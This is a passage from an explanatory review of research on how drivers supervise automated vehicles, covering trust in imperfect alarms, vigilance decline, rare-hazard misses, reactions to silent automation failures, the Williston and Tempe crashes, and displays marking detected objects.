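There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The viewing times in each group add up to between 104% and 111%, although a pilot can look at only one place at a time. Judging by the statistical tests, most analyses included only about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. Wickens and colleagues also appear to have used one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the difference in gauge-watching between the two imperfect aids would narrowly miss the usual standard for significance, but pilots with the perfect aid would still differ clearly from those with none.

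### Why the two effects overlap

Pilots with the alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges during silence about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid. If false alarms affected only compliance, the first group should have looked almost as little as the second. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the aid in general, even when it was silent. In an experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) likewise found that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses appeared to weaken only reliance.

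People may also react more to false alarms than to misses because false alarms are obvious and annoying, while misses are easy to overlook. The timing of errors also matters. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The more recently the system had made an error, the less reliable they thought it was and the less they trusted it. How much they relied on it depended on the type of error and on whether an alarm was sounding.

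Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether noticeability explains the difference. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and trust fell by a similar amount for both on several measures. Behaviour still differed in the way Meyer's theory predicts. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the alarm-prone one.

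So differences in how noticeable the errors were cannot explain the whole pattern, and neither can general trust, which was about equally low for both aids. People seem to remember what kind of error an aid makes and adjust to it. But this does not show that the two habits are independent, because the comparison is between two faulty aids. In the 2005 study, pilots also relied more on the alarm-prone aid than on the miss-prone one, even though the false alarms had reduced their reliance compared with a perfect aid.

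Making the errors equally noticeable also removed a difference that matters on the road, where drivers notice false alarms far more easily than misses. A driver whose detector makes both kinds of error could learn to doubt its alerts but still assume the road is clear when it gives none.

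## Do supervisors get worse with time, or because hazards are rare?

Both time and rarity make supervisors miss more hazards. People who monitor a road for 40 minutes detect fewer hazards towards the end than at the start, and people who meet few hazards miss a larger share of them than people who meet many. The two effects are easy to confuse because people on long watches are usually looking for something rare. They also call for different remedies, since a rest break might restore a tired driver but would not make hazards more common.

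### The clock test

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detection over a period of monitoring. Norman Mackworth, a British scientist, published the classic demonstration in 1948, after the Second World War had made the attention of radar operators a practical concern. People watched a clock hand that moved in small equal steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of these double jumps as the session went on. In tasks like this, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes.

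Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, compared research on driver vigilance with classic vigilance experiments. They listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals and a long session, and looked for them in 69 tasks from driver studies. Tasks that were part of normal driving had only 36% of the features on average, and they concluded that there was little overlap. But the studies left another 46% of the features unspecified. Of the features described in enough detail to judge, about two-thirds were present.

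A more serious problem is that signal frequency was reported for only 21% of these driving tasks. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell how much of a driver's poor detection is due to the signals being rare.

### Exhausted or bored?

One explanation of the vigilance decrement, overload, is that watching for a rare event is hard mental work and uses up attention faster than the person can recover it. The other, underload, is that so little happens that the person becomes less alert or starts thinking about something more interesting.

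*Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* applies the underload explanation to partial automation, where the driver's only task is to monitor the system. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, note that either too much or too little mental work can harm vigilance.

An extra task should make a driver miss more hazards if overload explains his misses, and fewer if boredom does.

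### Forty minutes in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had 22 drivers monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, looking out for dangerously stopped vehicles, which the car could not detect. Their detection rate fell during the drive, by over 30% according to a later paper, and their reactions slowed. They found the work demanding and stressful, which fits overload, but they also struggled to stay engaged, which fits underload.

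The same researchers ran a follow-up with 60 drivers. Rice Magazine's *Attention, Drivers!* reports that accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes the best success rate was only about 88%. The task was hard from the start. The simulated car drove through fog past a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds, and each was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 was dangerous, meaning its front end stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane.

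Drivers detected fewer hazards when stopped vehicles appeared more often, and when they could not predict which side of the road the next would be on. The researchers took this as evidence of overload, but a harder task causes more misses from the first minute, whether or not detection later declines. If drivers' attention were running out, detection should also have declined faster in the harder conditions, but the differences in decline were too small to rule out chance.

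Neither experiment had a group that drove manually, so neither could show that automation made the decline worse. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) later made that comparison in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* and found that the decline was worse with automation.

### A smaller decline, and sometimes none

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, found a much smaller fall. In their experiment, 117 students with driving licences watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and pressed a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 cars that passed, 68 crossed the line. The students detected 98.7% of the first 17 hazards and 93.8% of the last 17.

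That means the miss rate rose from 1.3% to 6.2%. Across the whole group, there were about 26 misses among the first 17 hazards and 123 among the last 17. Responses also slowed by an average of 86 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 60 mph to travel about 2.3 metres. The students had five seconds to respond to each hazard, which probably explains why they did so much better than the drivers looking into fog.

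Mishler and Chen also tested the two explanations by giving some students an extra task. During the drive, one group answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 mph, and a third group answered none. The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of hazards overall, while the other two each detected 94.5%.

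The general-knowledge questions helped, which is evidence against overload. But if boredom were the whole problem, the questions about the road should have helped too. Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions made the students more alert but also took their eyes off the oncoming cars, so the two effects cancelled out. They conclude that exhaustion and disengagement both contribute.

This may be right, but two opposing effects of unknown size can explain almost any result, and the experiment did not measure them separately. Eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes are also very light work, so the result is weak evidence about drivers with a demanding second task. The two explanations may also be compatible. Mishler and Chen describe a theory by Thomson and colleagues in which mind-wandering itself uses up attention, leaving a bored driver with less for the road.

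Some experiments have found no decline over time. Szalma and colleagues (2014) found that detection stayed level when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. Mishler and Chen cite a study of simulated air traffic control by Pop and colleagues (2012), in which the decline disappeared when people had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace.

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Cabrall and colleagues quote. In it, Lisanne Bainbridge drew on Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively when very little happens. The students who still caught 94 hazards in 100 near the end of a 45-minute drive are not a clear counterexample, because they met a hazard about every 40 seconds and Bainbridge was writing about people who see almost nothing.

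### Rare hazards

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, even if they are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in tasks such as searching luggage for weapons. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested it with dashboard-camera footage of real hazards.

Participants watched clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each hazard clip ended just before the filming driver visibly reacted, so that participants could not infer the hazard from a swerve. In the first experiment, 16 people did two sessions on different days. In one, 220 of 440 clips contained a hazard (50%), and in the other, 20 of 500 did (4%). After every answer, participants saw on the screen whether they were right.

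They missed 18.2% of hazards in the first kind of session and 39.7% in the second. Both sessions took about half an hour, so watching for longer cannot explain the difference. Four more experiments, each with new participants, varied the conditions.

| Condition | Misses when hazards were more common | Misses when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Told whether each answer was right | 18.2% (at 50%) | 39.7% (at 4%) |
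| Could correct each answer first | 18.0% (at 50%) | 34.1% (at 4%) |
| Told only about misses | 16.1% (at 50%) | 25.6% (at 4%) |
| Not told about individual answers | 23.6% (at 50%) | 26.6% (at 4%) |
| Told whether each answer was right, lower rates | 36.6% (at 10%) | 56.9% (at 1%) |

Letting people correct their answers made little difference, so they were not simply pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. In the experiment with the lowest rates, the researchers warned half of the 32 participants that people often miss rare events and told them to look for the rare hazards. The warning had no significant effect, but each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

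### A stricter threshold

Like a detector, a person has a threshold for reporting a hazard, which psychologists call a criterion. Signal detection theory separates the criterion from discrimination, the ability to tell a hazard from a clear road. Discrimination is measured by d′ ("d prime").

Suppose each glimpse of the road gives the observer an impression of danger, scored as a number. Clear roads score 0 on average and hazards score 2.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, called d′, is 2.4. The observer reports a hazard whenever the score is above his threshold. With a threshold of 1.4, he misses 16% of hazards and gives false alarms on 8% of clear roads. If he raises the threshold to 2.2 while his eyesight and attention stay the same, he misses 42% of hazards and gives false alarms on only 1.4% of clear roads.

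These invented figures are close to the real ones. In the first experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, the false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards became rare, while d′ did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53). Participants could still tell hazards from clear roads about as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard.

Raising the threshold can be sensible. In 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, the observer with the lower threshold makes about 84 errors (78 false alarms and 6 misses), while the observer with the higher threshold makes about 30 (13 false alarms and 17 misses). The higher threshold is therefore better for minimizing total errors, but the lower one is better if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

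The best threshold depends on the base rate of hazards (p) and on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm (λ):

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (λp)]

With d′ at 2.4 and both errors equally bad, the best threshold for reporting a hazard is 1.2 when half the clips contain one, and about 2.5 when 4% do. An observer who used the second threshold would miss 55% of hazards, more than the participants missed. The participants therefore needed less evidence to report a hazard than someone who only wanted a high score would have.

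On the road, a miss may be so much worse than a false alarm that the driver should not raise his threshold at all. When 4% of clips contain a hazard, the best threshold stays at 1.2 if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one stretch of road in 100,000 has a hazard, a miss would have to be about 100,000 times as bad. A fatal crash may be that much worse than a needless touch of the brakes, but few drivers can keep such a ratio in mind. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier research in which the consequences of errors affected people's thresholds less than the frequency of targets did.

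### Fatigue or a change of threshold?

Some of the decline over a long drive may also come from a change of threshold. In the experiment by Mishler and Chen, the practice session had about three hazards a minute and the main drive had 1.7. In the 60-driver follow-up, hazards were also about twice as common in practice as in the main drive. Drivers who start out expecting too many hazards might gradually become stricter about what counts as one as they learn how few there are. They would then detect fewer hazards over time without any loss of attention.

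False-alarm rates help distinguish a stricter threshold from a loss of discrimination, because only a stricter threshold lowers them. Mishler and Chen's students detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, but their false-alarm rate did not change significantly. Their thresholds became stricter and their discrimination got worse. The students who answered general-knowledge questions had the same practice session, but their thresholds rose less, so adjusting to a lower hazard rate cannot be the whole explanation.

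The results from the clips without feedback support the same conclusion. Those participants also practised with more hazards than they later met in the 4% session, and the researchers told them that hazards would be relatively rare. They still missed almost the same share of hazards as in the 50% session. People seem to need feedback on their errors before they become much stricter, and drivers in monitoring experiments usually get none.

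On real roads, nobody tells drivers whether they responded correctly. Kosovicheva and colleagues argue that drivers provide much of their own feedback, mostly about times when they did not need to brake, and that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. Such one-sided feedback might raise their thresholds even more than full feedback does, but none of the five experiments tested this. In a driving simulator, Beanland and colleagues (2014) did find that people took longer to spot buses when buses were rare, and longer to spot motorcycles when motorcycles were rare.

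### Drivers who feel more aware

A 2025 study at Macquarie University in Australia found that people recognised hazards more slowly with automation, on a drive too short for much of a vigilance decrement. According to the university's own account, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), George Nasser and Ben Morrison had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. At 60 km/h, that would take about six minutes.

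People using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than manual drivers did, but their cars travelled further before they reacted to a hazard. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

Nasser attributes the result to drivers paying less attention to the automation as their trust in it grows. Some of the extra distance could have a simpler cause, since drivers whose hands and feet are off the controls may take longer to act on a hazard even if they recognise it just as quickly. This would not explain the higher ratings, which suggest that drivers' own sense of being alert is a poor guide to when they need a break or should take back the steering.

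### More hazards than in a lifetime

With the invented figures used earlier for a real road, a driver covering 10,000 miles a year would go 200 years between hazards that his detector missed. Mishler and Chen showed each student 68 hazards in 45 minutes.

Researchers do this because they need enough hazards to measure a miss rate. In the 1% session of the dashcam experiment, a single miss changed a person's score by 20 percentage points. Showing each participant 100 hazards at that rate would have taken 10,000 clips, or more than eight hours of testing at the original pace.

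Such experiments probably make supervisors look better than they are, because hazards are more common in them than on real roads. Misses rose when hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, and again when they fell from 10% to 1%, and the rate on a real road is far below 1%. But nobody can simply extend the trend to driving, because a clip disappears after a third of a second, whereas a stopped truck grows larger in the windscreen until even an observer with a very high threshold would report it. On the road, a high threshold may cause a late response more often than a complete miss. At 75 mph, a car travels about 34 metres during each second of delay.

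Other features of the laboratory make supervisors look worse. Real drivers don't have to judge a half-hidden car in fog every two seconds, and they have much more reason to try hard than a participant pressing keys. Part of the decline over time may also occur only in experiments. A participant who has just practised with frequent hazards can start to demand more evidence before reporting one as the session goes on, whereas a driver on his usual commute expects nothing to happen from the start.

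Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that automation could worsen the low-prevalence effect by handling most of the hazards that drivers now handle themselves. If a car handles 95 of every 100 hazards, the ones that require the driver to act become 20 times rarer. The driver can still see the car brake for the others, which might keep him expecting stopped traffic or might teach him that the car will handle it. We can't tell which from the dashcam experiments, because the participants had no automation and had to judge every hazard themselves.

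## What do drivers do when the car misses something and gives no warning?

Most drivers brake or steer in time, but they react later than they would without the automation, and some look straight at the hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. Researchers have studied this by staging silent failures in simulators and on test tracks. The kind of failure matters, because a driver who copes when the car stops steering may still hit an obstacle the car does not detect.

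### When the car does not brake

*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of cruise control. Plain cruise control holds a set speed, so the driver has to brake whenever the traffic ahead slows down. Adaptive cruise control also brakes and accelerates to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. In a moving simulator in Gothenburg, 49 drivers followed a white van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with plain cruise control, then for about 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive. The third and sixth times it braked in the second drive, the adaptive system did not react, and the car continued at 100 km/h towards the slowing van.

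Drivers braked later in these failures than they did with plain cruise control, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The adaptive system had braked properly for the van only twice in the main drive before it first failed. Drivers reacted faster to the second failure than to the first, but they did not improve with plain cruise control. Afterwards, 27 of the 49 said they were first alerted by the car not braking as they expected. Another 12 mentioned the shrinking gap, and nine said they had noticed no failure.

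Some delay is reasonable, because a driver whose car normally brakes for him has to wait a moment to find out whether it will, while a driver with plain cruise control knows from the start that it won't. Everyone drove with plain cruise control first, so the order of the drives could also have affected the result. Practice should have made people faster in the second drive, which would hide part of the delay, but tiredness could have slowed them down.

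Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare two explanations. As a car closes in on a van, the van's image expands on the driver's retina, an effect called looming. The model measures looming as 1 divided by the time to collision at the current closing speed, so a value of 0.25 per second means that impact is four seconds away. The driver accumulates evidence (A) that he needs to brake, and brakes when it reaches 1:

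dA/dt = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

Here k is the weight the driver gives to unexpected looming, and m stands for all other evidence for or against braking.

One explanation is that drivers with adaptive cruise control expect the looming that a working system would allow, so only looming beyond that counts as evidence. The other is that supervising the system makes them less alert, which lowers k. The researchers estimated k at 4.8 for plain cruise control, but it had to be 1.6 for the second explanation to match the failures.

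Suppose looming stays at 0.25 per second (an invented figure), and ignore m and the noise. A driver who expects no looming brakes after 1/(4.8 × 0.25), or about 0.8 seconds. One who expects looming of 0.15 per second brakes after about 2.1 seconds, and one who expects none but is less alert brakes after 2.5 seconds. The two explanations therefore predict much the same behaviour.

The results did not settle which model is right. The expectation model did impressively well at predicting the average delay using only numbers fitted to the plain drive. The alertness model matched the spread of reaction times better and scored better on the Akaike information criterion (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better), which rewards a close fit and penalises adjustable numbers. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues count the extra adjustable number against the alertness model, but the score already includes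 that penalty. The alertness model also predicts a shorter delay when the van brakes harder. The delay did tend to be shorter, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### When the car stops steering

In Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), 30 drivers each experienced 12 silent failures on a simulated British motorway. At each failure, the car stopped controlling its steering and speed, and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, which made the car drift very slightly. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but there was no sound. Throughout both drives, the drivers read aloud words that appeared on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. In one drive, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

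The drivers took back control in all 360 cases. They needed about 2.2 seconds with the arrow task and 1.5 seconds without it. (The paper's results section gives these averages the other way round, but that would contradict its finding that the task slowed drivers down.) At 70 mph, a car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.7 seconds. The centre of the car left its lane 35 times with the arrow task and 15 times without it.

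The record was perfect partly because the researchers had told the drivers to expect failures and to take over when they noticed one. The drivers also got faster with practice, averaging 2.2 seconds at the first failure of a set and 1.6 seconds at the third. They took over sooner on curves than on straight roads, probably because a car that stops steering on a bend soon points the wrong way. Yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves, where it was harder to recover safely even with a quick response.

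In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard (2020) classified the severity of steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Drivers' response times depended on this severity and on how much other mental work they were doing.

A steering failure tests drivers differently from a detection failure because the car starts to move in the wrong direction, which the driver can see or feel. When the detector misses a stopped car, the driver's own car stays in its lane at the right speed until it hits something, so the obstacle is the only evidence of the failure. The cruise control experiment falls between the two. The car's motion did not change at the moment of failure, but drivers who had felt it brake for the van before could notice that this time it hadn't. The 360 successful takeovers are therefore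 weak evidence of how drivers would respond to a hazard that the car never detected.

*Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* (Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator study in which people wrote emails on a phone while supervising a Level 2 car. The car then silently failed to deal with a hazard, and the three drivers who took longest to look up hit it. The researchers also modelled the drivers' gaze patterns, and the time each driver took to look up fell within the range the model predicted from their gaze before the failure. These crashes fit the simplest explanation, that the driver was looking at something else.

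### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Looking away cannot explain all crashes of this kind. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) report three experiments in which 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, supervised a car on a test track. For half an hour, each driver's car followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, keeping its lane and distance almost perfectly. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend more than ten seconds earlier, before the car in front blocked the view again.

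In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, and one spent 39.6 seconds looking at the centre of the steering wheel. When they reached the obstacle, the car braked by itself. One driver was asleep, and only six steered, just one of them before the car braked.

The researchers then tried to fix the inattention. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. In the third, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom and up to two weeks before the drive. The training included videos and an explicit statement that the car did not detect objects on the road. In both experiments, a test leader watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder when the driver looked away for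 too long. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

This time the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The table shows how many drivers hit the obstacle. The counts come from *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a closer analysis of the same 76 drivers.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
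|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The reminders did get drivers to look at the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first experiment. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds.

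Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but no such rule. Seven of the nine who crashed under the rule were holding the wheel 15 seconds before impact. With groups this small, the results are compatible with anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more, so a hands-on rule might still help somewhat. But Pipkorn and colleagues found that it did not make drivers steer any earlier.

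Their analysis of the video also shows that none of the 21 braked. About half started to steer, but too late, and the rest never steered. A third never touched the wheel.

### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers crashed because they expected the car to avoid the obstacle. They compare this to two players who each leave a ball for the other, so it drops between them. One driver said he did not intervene "because I trusted the car". Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act.

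The trust ratings are consistent with this. After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.2 among drivers who crashed and 3.8 among the others. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 21 of the 46 drivers who reported high trust crashed, while none of the other 30 did. A typical high-trust driver started to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for a typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds.

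Drivers who see an obstacle and don't react make errors of omission, but they differ from Skitka's students, who probably did not see most of the events they missed. A driver who sees a garbage bag ahead may think the car is about to steer around it. He needs to know that it won't, and a system that only makes him look at the road does not give him that information.

Some drivers said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and distance so well. This inference is natural but poor, because steady lane-keeping is almost no evidence that a detector can recognise a garbage bag. The drivers had been told this in training. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of flawless driving can override what a driver has learned in a classroom.

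Drivers may also hold on to beliefs they had before the drive. In Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), *Mind Over Matter*, 16 drivers used Level 2 and simulated Level 3 automation on a public highway with two dashboard designs, one of which was meant to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers made errors of omission and commission with both designs, and the researchers attribute much of the misuse to preconceptions about what the automation could do.

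### How much did they see?

The case for expectation is less clear-cut than Victor and colleagues suggest when they describe the drivers who crashed as having "eyes on the conflict object". Although they had been looking towards the obstacle, ten of the 21 said they had not noticed it when it first came into view, and another was unsure. They may have had only the last three seconds to work out what to do. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away during the final five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash.

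Pipkorn and colleagues also compared high-trust drivers who crashed with high-trust drivers who didn't. Those who crashed seemed to show surprise later, although the difference did not meet the study's strict standard for significance. This suggests that trust and attention both contributed. A driver who expects the car to act and also notices the obstacle late has very little time to realize that the car won't act. Victor and colleagues consider inattentional blindness as an alternative explanation, but argue that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. For the ten who missed the first view of the obstacle, both explanations could be true.

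The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag may have cited trust in the car to explain the crash, while those who steered around it had evidence that they were not relying on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof of a cause.

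The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. They knew they were in a study, two test leaders were in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other drivers would. These conditions make 28% a poor estimate for real roads. But the behaviour was not just an artefact of the setting, since most of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act, which suggests they had not deliberately waited.

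None of the three experiments included people who drove the same route manually, so the experiments cannot show how many of the 21 crashes the automation caused. Still, it is hard to believe that a quarter of drivers would steer an ordinary car into a stationary one while looking at it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers started to respond to hazards significantly later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision.

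Pipkorn and colleagues would call the garbage bag a "system limitation", their term for an obstacle that the car was never designed to detect. They reserve "silent failure" for a system that is not working as intended. The distinction matters to an engineer, who can repair a fault but has to redesign the system to remove a limitation. Drivers get no warning in either case, though they could in principle have read about the limitation beforehand.

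### One failure does not teach drivers about another

In the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, the car slowly drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Drivers in the third experiment who met the bag without a drift beforehand hit it at about the same rate, although they had also had more training.

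Drivers in the cruise control and motorway experiments did improve after a failure, but those experiments repeated the same kind of failure. A driver who has seen his car wander out of its lane learns to watch its steering, but may learn nothing about whether it can detect a bag. Victor and colleagues also suggest that drivers may have regained their trust during the 15 minutes of good driving between the two events. If drivers learn only about failures they have already met, experience will protect them least from unfamiliar hazards, which are also the ones a detector is most likely to miss.

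### Williston and Tempe

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph as the truck was turning left across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the car had not identified the truck as a hazard and gave no warning, and that neither the car nor the driver braked or steered to avoid it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and during those 37 minutes the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

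The board concluded that the truck driver failed to give way and that the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticised a design that let him disengage from driving for so long. The car measured force on the steering wheel but had no camera on the driver's face, so its records do not show where he was looking. Inattention is the most likely explanation, since the truck was in view for several seconds. But given the test-track results, it is possible that he saw the truck and expected the car to brake.

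On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator supervising from the driver's seat killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Louw and colleagues, citing press coverage from 2018, write that the software dismissed Herzberg as a false positive. The NTSB later reported instead that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash.

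The operator was watching television on her phone, as *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* also recounts. She looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash and, like the drivers in the study by Schwarz and colleagues, looked up too late. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency.

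Neither crash shows that a display caused the error. The Tesla's instrument panel showed the vehicle ahead when the car had detected one, but nobody knows whether the driver looked at the panel or concluded anything from an empty picture. The Uber operator told investigators soon after the crash that she had been monitoring the system's screen. If that were true, the Tempe crash might be an example of someone relying on a display that left out a real hazard, but the board concluded that she had been looking at her phone. Even a recording of a driver staring at an empty display would not show whether he would have seen the hazard without it. The experiments on braking, steering and obstacles don't answer that question either, because they did not vary what the car showed of its surroundings.

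### The findings of 2026

The official findings of 2026 describe the same combination of a missed hazard and a late or absent warning, but they cover the cars in more detail than the drivers' expectations. The San Antonio driver was hardly looking at the road, so his crash resembles the Tempe crash and the phone experiment, not the cases where drivers watched a garbage bag approach.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD mainly concerns visibility warnings that came late or not at all. An earlier warning would help a driver who is looking elsewhere. It might be even more useful to one who is watching the road and waiting for the car to act, because he would learn that it may not. But to find out how often drivers on real roads wait in this way, investigators would have to establish what a driver expected as well as where he looked, and no sensor in the car records what he expected.

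## Does showing what the car has detected help drivers notice what it has not?

Marking the objects a car has detected can make drivers feel more aware of the road, but it is much less clear that the marks help them notice what the car has missed. In a direct test with 48 drivers, the display had no significant effect of its own on whether they took over. Showing drivers where the car plans to go has produced better results, partly because a planned path can point straight at the danger.

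### Two predictions

One prediction is that drivers will notice what the car has missed because it has no bounding box. A driver who sees three pedestrians but boxes around only two would realise that the car hasn't detected the third. The test-track drivers who watched a garbage bag approach and waited for the car to steer around it had no such sign. If the car had put a box around everything except the bag, some of them might have realised in time that it hadn't detected the bag.

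The opposite prediction is that the boxes make a driver less likely to notice a missed object, because they reassure him or hold his attention. When coloured boxes smoothly follow cars and cyclists, the detector looks reliable, and the boxes draw his eyes to the objects inside them. He may then never look at the unmarked object, and so never notice that its box is missing.

Both predictions could be right, because they concern different steps. To catch a hazard that the car has missed, the driver must see it in time and then act. Suppose, with invented figures, that without boxes he sees 90% of these hazards in time and acts on 80% of those he sees, so he catches 72%. If boxes raise the share he acts on to 95% but lower the share he sees to 80%, he catches 76%. If they lower the share he sees to 70%, he catches 66.5%, which is worse than having no boxes. An experiment that only counts takeovers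 measures the combined result, so it could find no difference even if boxes had large, opposite effects on the two steps.

To notice that the detector has missed something, the driver also has to know what a missing box means. If the display marks everything the detector recognises, an unmarked pedestrian is certainly a miss. But suppose the detector recognises 95 of every 100 objects, and the designers mark only 60% of those to avoid clutter. The display then leaves 43 objects unmarked, 38 that the detector recognised and 5 that it missed. Only about 12% of the unmarked objects are misses, so a driver would soon learn to ignore a missing box.

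The position of the boxes matters too. Most of the experiments used augmented reality, which places computer graphics over the driver's view of the road. A driver looking at an unmarked pedestrian through an overlay can see that the box is missing. With a dashboard screen, he has to compare the screen with the road to find the omission, so results from overlays may overstate how useful dashboard screens are.

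### Six missed hazards

Wang and colleagues tested overlays on 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The drivers were 28 years old on average and familiar with driver-assistance systems. Twelve had no overlay, twelve saw boxes around detected objects, twelve saw the car's planned path, and twelve saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

Experimenters drove the route beforehand, and a program replayed the recording with the graphics added. The simulated car had no detector of its own. Each driver met the same six silent failures, in which the researchers left out the box that should have appeared around the hazard, drew the planned path straight through the hazard, or did both. Three hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board.

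The experiment therefore compares the same missed hazards with and without a display that marks other objects. Such comparisons are scarce, and Wang and colleagues write that very few researchers had tested ways to help drivers during silent failures. For the three hidden hazards, though, drivers could learn nothing from a missing box until the hazard came into view, because even a perfect detector would have had nothing to mark before then.

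Drivers took over in a reported 85.5% of cases, or 186 of 218. But 48 drivers with six failures each should give 288 cases, and the paper does not account for the other 70. The true rate could be anywhere from 65%, if drivers took over in none of those, to 89%, if they took over in all of them.

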